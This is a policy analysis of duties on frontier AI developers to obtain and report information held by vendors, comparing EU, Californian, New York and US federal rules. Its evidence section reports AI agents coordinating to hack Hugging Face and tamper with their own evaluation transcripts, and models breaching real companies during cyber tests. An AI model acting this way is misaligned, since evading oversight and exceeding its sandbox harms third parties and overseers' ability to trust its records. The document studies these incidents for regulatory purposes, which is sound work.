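# Duties of AI Developers to Obtain and Report Information Held by Their Vendors

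## What vendors know about frontier AI development

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by how much computation they use for training. Few of them make a model entirely from their own resources. A developer may rent computing power from a cloud company, license text and other data, pay labelling firms whose workers write and grade examples, bring in outside evaluators to test the model for dangerous abilities, and commission research. The firms that provide these things are its vendors. The term does not cover companies and people who use the finished model.

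Vendors keep records to bill customers, pay staff and defend themselves against lawsuits. Some of these records are relevant to what governments want to know about AI development, but reporting duties fall mostly on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from a Washington think tank, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main US state laws on frontier AI, impose obligations only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that never became law, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. A regulator under either statute would therefore usually have to seek a vendor's information through the developer, and whether the regulator gets it depends largely on whether the developer has a duty to obtain it.

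### What each kind of vendor records

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, provides the most systematic public evidence on these gaps. It scored 13 companies on 100 items of public disclosure, 34 of which concern the inputs to a model: data, labour, computing power and cost. The average company earned 9.2 of those 34 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and IBM earned all 34. The index measures only what companies publish, so a company may have missed a point because it withheld the information or because it never had it.

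Electricity is the easiest case to see. A developer that rents its chips could estimate the energy of a training run as

energy ≈ number of chips × average power per chip × hours × overhead factor,

where the overhead factor accounts for cooling and for losses in power conversion. The developer knows the number of chips and the hours, because it pays for them, and it can often read the chips' power draw from software. The overhead it must take from the data-centre operator, who has the meters, or else guess. Take an invented run of 10,000 chips drawing one kilowatt each for 90 days. The chips use 21.6 gigawatt-hours. With an overhead factor of 1.1 the site uses 23.8, and with a factor of 1.4 it uses 30.2, a difference larger than a quarter of what the chips themselves consumed.

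Wan and colleagues ran into this problem in earlier editions of their index and changed the scoring after talking to companies. A developer now earns the point if it states that it lacks a figure and names the party that has it. Few developers have done so. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the energy used in the final training run, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the nine points for computing, including the one for naming their compute provider. AI21 Labs published a range of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024 (the width suggests an estimate, not a meter reading) and nothing in 2025. Google and Amazon also disclosed no environmental figures for training, though they run their own data centres and can hardly claim that another firm has the data. Vendors' control of the data therefore explains at most some of the missing disclosures.

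A developer that licenses data may not know where it came from. When it buys an archive of articles from a broker, it usually gets a promise that the broker had the right to sell them. The broker may know much more: which publishers supplied the articles, whether the authors agreed and on what terms, and whether some of the archive was scraped from websites. Of the 13 companies, only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Wan and colleagues add that outsiders know little about the contracts, including what individual creators receive. They attribute part of the secrecy to copyright litigation, which led Anthropic to settle one case for $1.5 billion. A company facing such litigation has a reason not to publish the origin of its data. It may also have a reason to avoid learning the origin, a choice economists call strategic ignorance.

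Labelling firms hold personnel records. The index includes questions about how the workers behind a developer's largest sources of human-made data are paid, where they live and what protections they have. A developer that buys labels by the task has the instructions it wrote, the labels it received and an invoice, while the labelling firm keeps the pay slips, hours, complaints and names of subcontractors. In the 2024 edition, several companies answered the labour questions by stating that they used no human labour to create training data. A company that also bought ready-made data could not say this with confidence unless it had asked the seller how the data was created. If a labelling firm's workers paste in answers from a chatbot, the firm is delivering synthetic data in place of human-made data, and it is better placed than its client to notice.

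Outside evaluators differ from other vendors because their product is information about the model. Often the model runs on the developer's servers while the evaluator runs the test environment. The developer can then log the prompts and replies, and the evaluator has the remaining information, which includes what the model's commands did inside the environment, the network traffic, the scoring and the runs abandoned halfway. The evaluator may therefore be the first to notice an incident during a test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein presumably knew about these vulnerabilities before Anthropic did.

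Most of the terms on which evaluators work are not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risk. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

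If AI agents can reach a developer's copy of a test log, a second copy on a vendor's machines becomes valuable evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to cyber evaluations in isolation from one another, coordinated, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI was running those evaluations itself, so no vendor held the logs.

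The newest question raised by contract research is how much of the work an AI system did. Governments have begun to care about this because AI that speeds up AI research could make progress hard to follow. Chan and colleagues want this reported to governments and auditors in a standard form. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from a US advocacy group, would have developers file disclosures every quarter and after material changes. Charnock and colleagues would ask how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Chan and colleagues expect much of the data to exist only inside the companies that are automating their research. When a developer has contracted the research out, that company is the contractor.

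A proposed measure makes the difficulty concrete. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100.

A rising capital share may indicate that machines are replacing researchers. If a developer spends 60 on computing and 40 on staff, its capital share is 60%. If it then hands half of the staff work to a contractor for a fee of 20, its own books still show 60%. But if the contractor spends 15 of that 20 on running AI agents, the share including the contractor's spending is 75%, and the extra 15 points appear only in the contractor's accounts. A footnote in the paper mentions a broader variant, the "network-adjusted capital share", which concerns whether research could sustain itself without human labour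 anywhere in the supply chain. No developer could calculate that from its own books.

### A copy, a right, or only a request

A developer may still be able to obtain a record that a vendor holds. Three situations are possible, and the law may treat them quite differently.

Sometimes the developer already holds a copy of the vendor's information. The accounts department may have the cloud company's usage statement, and an employee may have the evaluator's final report in their inbox. But a large company can have a document for months without anyone who writes its regulatory reports knowing about it. When seven companies agreed to prepare disclosures for the transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave them four weeks, with up to two more on request, partly so that they could collect information from different teams.

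In other cases the developer has no copy of the information but has a contractual right to see it. A contract may let the developer inspect a labelling firm's payroll records, for instance, or require an evaluator to hand over full logs on request. Such a right is of little use until the developer exercises it, and it may become useless if the vendor deletes the records on a schedule. People can disagree in good faith about whether a developer "has" information that it could request but never has.

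The developer can get other facts only by asking the vendor, which may agree, refuse, charge a fee or give a vague answer. Vendors often have legitimate reasons to refuse. A labelling firm may work for several rival developers and have promised each of them confidentiality, and the power meter in a data hall may also cover other tenants. A developer may also fail to ask because it does not know that a record exists.

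One vendor can present all three situations at once. An evaluator might deliver its report, owe the developer its transcripts on request, and have no duty to share the network logs of its test environment. The developer helped to settle these terms when it negotiated the contract, so "we had no right to the records" is a weaker excuse than it first appears, at least for a developer with the bargaining power to insist on access.

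A developer may hold information from a vendor that it has promised to keep confidential. The transparency index generally still awards the point if the company is clear about the contractual obligation. This seems fair to a company that volunteers information. A legislature need not be so accommodating, because if a private contract could always override a reporting duty, developers and vendors could easily contract out of the law.

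### Reporting and obtaining, results and steps

A duty to report requires a developer to disclose what it knows, while a duty to obtain requires it to look for information it does not yet have. A developer with only a duty to report can leave its data centre's meter readings out of a report without breaching that duty if it has never seen them. If it also has a duty to obtain, it has to explain why it has not seen them.

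Another distinction cuts across this one. A rule can demand a result, such as a complete and correct figure, or it can demand steps, such as a written request to the vendor and a follow-up if no answer comes. Using the electricity example again:

| | Rule about results | Rule about steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report** | The report must include every meter reading in the developer's possession. | Before filing, the developer must search its own records by a set procedure. |
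| **Duty to obtain** | The report must include the correct meter reading, whoever has it. | The developer must ask the operator for the reading and keep the request and the reply. |

The harshest of these rules requires the developer to report the correct figure, no matter who holds it. A developer could do everything in its power and still break this rule because an operator refused to answer. The rule is also hard to enforce, since a regulator cannot tell that a figure is missing or wrong without an independent way to learn the right one. Rules that require developers to take certain steps are easier on honest developers and give the regulator something to inspect. But a company can take every step and still learn nothing, especially if it words its requests to avoid getting useful answers.

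Self-reported figures are difficult to check even when no vendor is involved. Chan and colleagues concede that companies would collect most of the data for their proposed measures of automation themselves, and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They propose that independent third parties corroborate the results. Vendor-held information is harder still to check, because the developer may pass on a false figure from the vendor in good faith, or report no figure and truthfully say that the vendor supplied none.

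A legislature or regulator must decide whether a developer has any duty to obtain the information its vendors hold and, if so, whether a single written request is enough or the developer must press the vendor, pay for the information, renegotiate the contract or change supplier. It must also decide what evidence would let an outsider distinguish a real search from a staged one. Finally, it needs a way to enforce the duty even though the regulator will seldom see the records that the developer failed to obtain.

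## What AI laws and bills require of vendor-held information

AI laws tend to specify what a developer must disclose but not how it should get the information. This matters most for planned disclosures, which a developer prepares on a schedule or before it releases a model. Incident reports, by contrast, follow a particular event and have their own deadlines. A developer usually has months to prepare a planned disclosure, so a law could reasonably require it to question its vendors, but few of the laws and bills do.

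### The European documentation rules

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, not only to frontier developers. A provider must write technical documentation covering at least the items in the Act's Annex XI and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The provider need not publish this documentation, but it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The article does not mention information that only a provider's vendor has.

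Most of Annex XI covers information a developer will almost certainly have, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and licence. Two items concern information in vendors' records: the provenance of the training data, including how the developer obtained and selected it, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If the consumption is unknown, the developer may estimate it from the computing resources used.

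A developer that has never asked its data-centre operator for a meter reading can truthfully say that it does not know the energy consumption, and the annex does not require it to ask before estimating. The Act therefore requires developers to calculate energy consumption but not to obtain measurements from their vendors.

The Model Documentation Form goes into more detail. It is part of the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025 to help providers comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither has committed to the form, though both remain bound by Annex XI. A signatory must enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. If it cannot estimate this because a compute or hardware supplier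 has not provided critical information, it enters "N/A" and states what kind of information it lacks.

The drafters clearly had an uncooperative vendor in mind, which is rare in AI regulation. But developers would seem to need the exception rarely, because they can make a crude estimate from the number of chips, the hours they ran and a published power rating, even if they have to guess the overhead factor. The exception makes most sense when a cloud company rents out chips of its own design and publishes no power rating for them. Otherwise, "N/A" probably means that the developer did not want to publish a rough number or that nobody tried to estimate one.

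An official reading the form could not tell which, because it has no field for the date of a request, the supplier's answer or the supplier's name. The transparency index of Wan and colleagues is stricter about the name, since a company that lacks a figure earns credit only if it names the party that has it. Adding the supplier's name to the European form would take a developer one line, and the AI Office could then ask the supplier.

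The entries on data require just as little. A provider must describe how it obtained the rights to data from third parties, but it can answer from its own contract with a broker and does not have to find out whether the broker had those rights to sell.

Earlier drafts of the code went further, and were the nearest European drafters came to a duty to obtain information from data vendors. The November 2024 draft would have committed signatories to copyright due diligence before contracting for someone else's dataset, and encouraged them to ask the seller how it had respected authors' opt-outs. By March 2025 the drafters had narrowed this to reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that collected a dataset had followed websites' instructions to stay out. The final code has no such measure. Its rules on collecting data cover crawling by the provider and by firms working on its behalf,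 but not datasets the provider buys ready-made.

### The public summary of training data

The Commission published its template for the public summary in July 2025. A provider reports the size of its training data in broad ranges. For text, these are under one billion tokens (words or fragments of words), one billion to ten trillion, and over ten trillion. The provider then describes its sources: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data.

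For commercially licensed data, the provider states whether it has licences from rights holders and what kinds of content they cover, such as text or images. It need not name the licensors. For private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, it lists the ones already publicly known and describes the rest in general terms. The provider can answer all of this from its purchasing files without asking its vendors, mostly because the template requires so little detail.

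The template requires a provider to describe crawling done by other firms on its behalf as well as its own, and to list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10% by volume. If a contractor ran the crawler, it may have the only complete list of domains. The template also covers synthetic data that another firm generated for the provider. These entries implicitly require the provider to obtain facts from its vendors, because it cannot complete them otherwise, but the template has no instructions for doing so.

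An effort standard applies only to older models. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. If some of the information is unavailable despite the provider's "best efforts", or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, the provider must state the gap and justify it. This standard allows for the fact that developers built these models before the template existed, and some will have thrown records away.

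The Commission's notice contains no equivalent exception for newer models. If a crawling contractor goes bankrupt and its domain list disappears, the developer of an old model can explain the loss. For a new model, the missing wording could mean that the developer must produce the list whatever happened, or that the drafters expected developers to arrange for the records in advance, since they now knew what the template required. The second reading seems fairer, but it comes close to a duty to write better contracts, which neither the Act nor the template states.

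### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 is shorter and, read literally, more demanding. Since January 2026, developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians have had to post documentation about their training data, including a high-level summary of the datasets in twelve categories. The statute covers systems released since the start of 2022 and is not limited to frontier developers.

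Five of the twelve categories concern the developer's own conduct: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned or modified them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. A developer should know these things, although it may be wrong about synthetic data if workers at its labelling firm used a chatbot. Another four concern the datasets' contents: the number of data points, their types, and whether they include personal information or aggregate information about consumers. A developer with a copy of the data can investigate these, at some expense.

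Developers depend heavily on the seller for the remaining three: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether any of the data has copyright, trademark or patent protection, and the period over which the data was collected. A developer that bought an archive from a broker may be unable to work out any of these from the files.

AB 2013 does not specify how much effort a developer must make to obtain information, and it has no qualifier such as "to the extent known". On a strict reading, a developer that cannot name the source of a purchased dataset has broken the law, even if the broker refused to disclose it. On a looser reading, based on the words "high-level summary", the developer could name the broker as the source and say that the dataset may contain copyrighted work. That answer would be true but nearly useless, and the statute does not require the developer to ask the broker anything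 before giving it.

xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels them to speak. In March 2026 the district judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, which left it in force. The dispute concerns facts that xAI has and wants to keep to itself. Even a final ruling on those arguments need not settle what a developer owes the public when the facts are with a supplier.

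### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish a report that describes the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

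These duties cover the developer's assessments but not the raw facts behind them. If an evaluator's logs contain a worrying episode that does not appear in any assessment, the developer can omit it from the quarterly summary without contradicting anything. SB 53 does not require the developer to request the logs.

A developer can still bind itself to obtain information from its vendors. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, an overview of the rules, notes that a framework must describe the developer's engagement with third parties and that the commitments in it are legally binding, with fines for breaking them. If a developer promises in its framework to collect full transcripts from every outside evaluator, the promise becomes enforceable. This lets each company design procedures that suit its own vendors, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid specific commitments about vendors, since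 they could be fined for breaking them.

SB 53 could also give rise to a duty of inquiry through its prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The prohibition exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that repeats an evaluator's mistaken result would normally fit this exception. A developer that calls a model safe while knowing that an evaluator holds logs the developer has not read might not, since a court could ask whether it was reasonable to make the statement without checking them. This argument applies only to a developer that makes a claim, so one that keeps its report vague runs little risk.

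New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's model, requiring a framework and periodic reports from the developer. Illinois has since passed a third framework statute, SB 315.

Politics may plausibly explain the silence about vendors. CSIS found that the more ambitious state bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California required them to, but few were publishing anything about what their suppliers had refused to tell them. Legislators who copied current practice therefore had no reason to mention such refusals.

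### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House. It would require a large frontier developer to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and incurred at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures.

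The expenditures that determine whether a developer is large enough to regulate include any amounts it has paid for training, fine-tuning, security or evaluation, so payments to vendors count. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risk and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but neither the framework provisions nor the annual audit provisions require the developer to collect vendors' records.

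The bill would require more information about the suppliers of one type of vendor, the licensed "independent verification organizations" it would create to assess the largest developers. An applicant for a licence would have to tell the Commerce Department which subcontractors it proposes to use and what technical qualifications their staff have. The bill would not require developers to list their labelling firms, data brokers or research contractors in their frameworks.

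Whether a company falls under the bill can depend on another firm's records. The computing threshold for a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A company that heavily modifies a model it obtained elsewhere may know how much computing it used but only be able to guess how much the original developer used. If the total is near the threshold, the original developer's figure determines whether the bill applies, but the definition does not specify whether the company must ask for it.

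Regulations under the House of Representatives bill could still create a duty to obtain information from vendors. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. The bill allows, but does not require, these rules to make a developer describe how it gets logs from outside evaluators.

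The bill's text may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Under her version, developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people, and submit to audits of it. Her version would override only less strict state laws.

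Other bills would let the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, set the details. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. It would have the commission require documentation before an AI model reaches the market and throughout its life, including detailed summaries of training-data sources and the computing power used. The commission would write the requirements with the Commerce Department and other federal bodies, and could include rules on what a developer must do when a supplier holds the information. A Senate measure from September would also make the commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

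In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a bill of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. It would also override certain state laws, including some of California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If Congress replaces a state disclosure law with a federal one and neither addresses vendors, the rules on vendor-held information will be no stronger, and the state could find it harder to fill the gap.

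### Filings on automated research

The most detailed scheme for regular reporting is a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on AI systems that do AI research. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter on how far they have automated their research and development, and would also report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

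The group borrowed this structure from US securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and report major events on Form 8-K. Congress would fix four broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would set the measurement rules. Developers would have to base their filings on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category. Their own estimates, such as the number of researcher-hours that AI has replaced, would only supplement these measures. Each filing would also report on human oversight, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. The filings would be confidential, and only the category on safety, evaluation and oversight would have public summaries.

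The blueprint does not mention the developer's vendors. It refers to each developer's automation of "its" research and development, which might or might not include work that the developer has contracted out. Counting that work can make a large difference. For example, a developer that uses 1,000 units of research computing in a quarter, 300 of them on autonomous work, would report a share of 30% if it counted only its own use. If its contractor used another 200 units on the developer's research, 180 of them on autonomous work, the combined share would be 480 out of 1,200, or 40%.

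Figures on oversight could be even more misleading. Suppose the developer's own agents produce 600 outputs and its staff review 300, a rate of 50%. The contractor's agents produce 4,000 outputs and the contractor's staff review 400, but the developer sees only the finished product. The combined review rate is 700 out of 4,600, or about 15%. An official with only the developer's filing would think people had reviewed half of the work.

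ARI's proposed record-keeping rules would not close this gap. Developers would have to keep internal records, which the regulator could send an accredited examiner to inspect. They would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to retain the required records. But a developer that never asked its contractor about review rates has not knowingly made a false statement about them and has no record of them to retain. Unless the measurement rules expressly include contractors, developers would be better off not asking under the blueprint.

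Securities law, from which ARI took its forms, has a rule for this situation. A listed company may omit a required fact that only an unaffiliated outsider knows, but it must then state the result of its request to that outsider. The blueprint could include a similar rule without other changes.

In October 2026, ARI released a new proposal that would have major developers report whether, and to what extent, they use "their own technology" to help build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal's timing to a federal task force under Jay Clayton that is shaping the government's relationship with developers. Read literally, "their own technology" would not cover a contractor whose agents run on a rival's model. The phrase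 is a journalist's paraphrase and may be narrower than the proposal, but a statute with the same wording would have the same gap.

Others have argued for more openness about automated research without discussing its supply chain. Noahpinion's blog post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that companies should disclose how much research they are automating, how they manage the risks and what incidents have occurred, because much of the best information stays inside the companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Records on a cloud company's machines could help with this verification, since the developer cannot secretly edit them.

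### Which measures need a vendor's data

The case for requiring developers to obtain vendor information depends on the measure being reported. A cloud company can tell a developer how much computing power it used, but generally not what share went to autonomous research, because only the developer knows what each job was for. A developer can therefore calculate the main ARI measure for its own rented machines without the cloud company's help. It needs vendor data only for work that someone else carries out.

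The same is true of most of the metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed in March 2026. Besides the capital share of research spending, they include how researchers divide their time and incidents in which an AI system subverts its developer's controls. A developer can survey its own researchers, but it must ask a contractor about the contractor's staff, and an outside evaluator about incidents in the evaluator's test environment. Likewise, when a contractor does the work, the contractor would have to answer the questions that Charnock and colleagues would put to developers.

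Research contractors and evaluators thus matter more for these filings than data-centre operators, but for the European energy figure the operator matters most. A rule that attached the duty to particular measures, and required developers to include outsourced work in both the numerator and the denominator, would therefore be more useful than a single clause telling them to consult "their suppliers".

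Chan and his co-authors recommend that companies and independent organisations begin to track the metrics and that governments support them, but they do not propose such a legal duty. Their network-adjusted capital share reflects the supply chain, but they do not specify who would have to hand over the data. ARI proposes a mandatory scheme but does not mention vendors. Combined, the two proposals come close to a duty to obtain vendor-held information, though neither contains one.

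### What developers have disclosed so far

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much developers disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Harder questions and a changed group of companies may explain part of the fall. Training data and computing were among the areas where companies disclosed least.

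The index is poor evidence of legal compliance. It scored companies by its own criteria in 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and before the Commission could enforce Article 53. It does show how much the laws would have to change what companies disclose. Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data to the index, and the first category of information that AB 2013 requires is the sources or owners of datasets. If California's courts read that category strictly, most of the other companies that offer systems to Californians will have to publish information they had chosen to withhold, but very little will change if the courts accept "data from commercial providers" as a source.

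Energy reporting will be harder to track because the European documentation is confidential. The public cannot see how many providers enter "N/A" or which kinds of information they say they lack. The AI Office could collect the forms and publish a count of these entries. If several customers of one cloud company reported lacking the same figure, that would suggest that the supplier was the obstacle. If one customer reported the figure and another did not, the second would need to explain why.

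The table compares the main texts. "None stated" means the provisions set no standard for how hard a developer must try to obtain a fact.

| Text | Planned disclosure | Vendor-held facts | Effort required | If a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Annex XI, and the Model Documentation Form** | Technical documentation, on request | Relevant to energy and data provenance | None stated; the developer may estimate energy | For energy, "N/A" and the kind of information missing |
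| **EU training-data summary** | Public summary by type of source | Includes crawling and synthetic data produced on the provider's behalf | "Best efforts" for models marketed before 2 August 2025; otherwise none stated | For older models, state and justify the gap; no equivalent wording for newer ones |
| **California AB 2013** | Public documentation in twelve categories | Not mentioned, though three categories depend heavily on sellers | None stated | No provision |
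| **California SB 53** (New York's RAISE Act is similar) | Framework, release reports and periodic risk summaries | Mentioned only through the use of outside evaluators | None stated, but the developer's own framework binds it | No provision; an exception protects reasonable statements in good faith |
| **FRONTIER Act, as introduced** | Framework and annual compliance audit | No duty to collect them in the framework and audit provisions | None stated there | Regulations could address it |
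| **House bill on foundation models** | Training-data sources, computing power and testing | Left to the FTC's rules | Left to the FTC's rules | Left to the FTC's rules |
| **ARI blueprint** | Quarterly and material-change filings on automated research | Not mentioned | None stated, beyond keeping internal records | Penalties only for knowingly false statements or failure to keep required records |
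| **Chan, Padarath and colleagues' metrics** | Voluntary tracking of research automation | Relevant to outsourced research | None stated | No legal consequence |

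## When a vendor's knowledge starts the developer's reporting clock

Developers must report a serious incident within days or hours, and the law has to define when that period starts. If the incident happens in a vendor's test environment, the vendor may notice it weeks before the developer does. A 72-hour deadline that runs from the vendor's discovery can then expire before the developer hears of the incident, while one that runs from the developer's discovery can start long after the damage.

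### The words that start the clock

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act does not define "discovering" and has no provision on what a contractor or evaluator knows. The natural reading is that the clock starts when someone at the developer finds out. A state lawyer could still argue that an evaluator working on the developer's behalf discovered the incident for it, and the text does not rule that out.

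New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), that period starts with either "a determination" that an incident has occurred or the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The governor's earlier signing memo, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. With the added wording, a developer that has read an alarming test log can no longer gain time by putting off its conclusion. But the developer must still have learned the facts, and it is not clear that a log only the evaluator has read would count.

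The bill does not specify who makes the "determination". On a very literal reading, an evaluator's written finding might start the clock, though the drafters probably meant a determination by the developer. New York can settle the point more easily than California. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, while the Californian agency does not. Illinois's SB 315 will also set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027.

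The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, describes the two-day period as running from when the signatory "becomes aware", and the 15-day period from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer may hear that a company has been attacked and learn only much later that its own model was responsible. An evaluator with the test logs could know this first, but these periods depend on when the signatory becomes aware. Signatories also undertake to tell deployers and users how to report incidents, but this does not oblige an evaluator to report them.

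### One evaluator and four developers

In 2026, a fault at one vendor, the security company Irregular, affected four developers. Irregular tests what models can do in cyberattacks, and it ran evaluations in environments that had live internet access when they should have been closed off. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies, which they mistook for part of the exercise.

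Anthropic's breaches involved Irregular, but Anthropic found them itself. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs. It began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July. When it told the public on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the organisations, and the other two had not noticed the incidents.

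The earliest incidents happened in April, so at least 85 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of them, even though Anthropic had the transcripts. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta learned of its breach from Irregular. Meta confirmed the breach publicly on 5 August. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing* adds that Irregular had identified the breach before it alerted Meta. OpenAI had disclosed its own case related to Irregular on 4 August, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

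Google's tests took place in May. Irregular notified Google at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. The public learned of the breaches about seven weeks later, on 18 September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Google said, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), that it had made sure the three companies knew. It had seen no need for a public announcement because, in its view, the model's safety mechanisms had worked.

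| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrusions** | From April | Date unclear | May |
| **Who held the logs** | Anthropic had the transcripts | Unclear from press accounts | Unclear from press accounts |
| **Who learned first** | Anthropic | Irregular | Apparently Irregular |
| **Developer learned** | 23–24 July | Apparently late July | End of July |
| **Public learned** | 30 July | By 5 August | 18 September |
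| **US frontier AI law requiring a report** | Apparently none | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| **EU reporting duty** | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault before Anthropic's own review. Irregular therefore probably found the Meta and Google incidents by checking whether the problem Anthropic had reported affected other clients. If so, Irregular knew only a few days before Google did, and a law that counted Irregular's knowledge as Google's would have made Google's deadline less than a week earlier. Nobody at Irregular or Google seems to have known for most of the time between May and late July.

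### Whether any law required a report

SB 53 had been in force since January, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Nothing in the public accounts of the Irregular incidents fits any of these categories, so the 15-day reporting clock apparently never started, regardless of who knew about the incidents. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the same events in 2027 would probably not require a report in New York either. If a developer had filed a report out of caution, outsiders might not know,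 since both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws.

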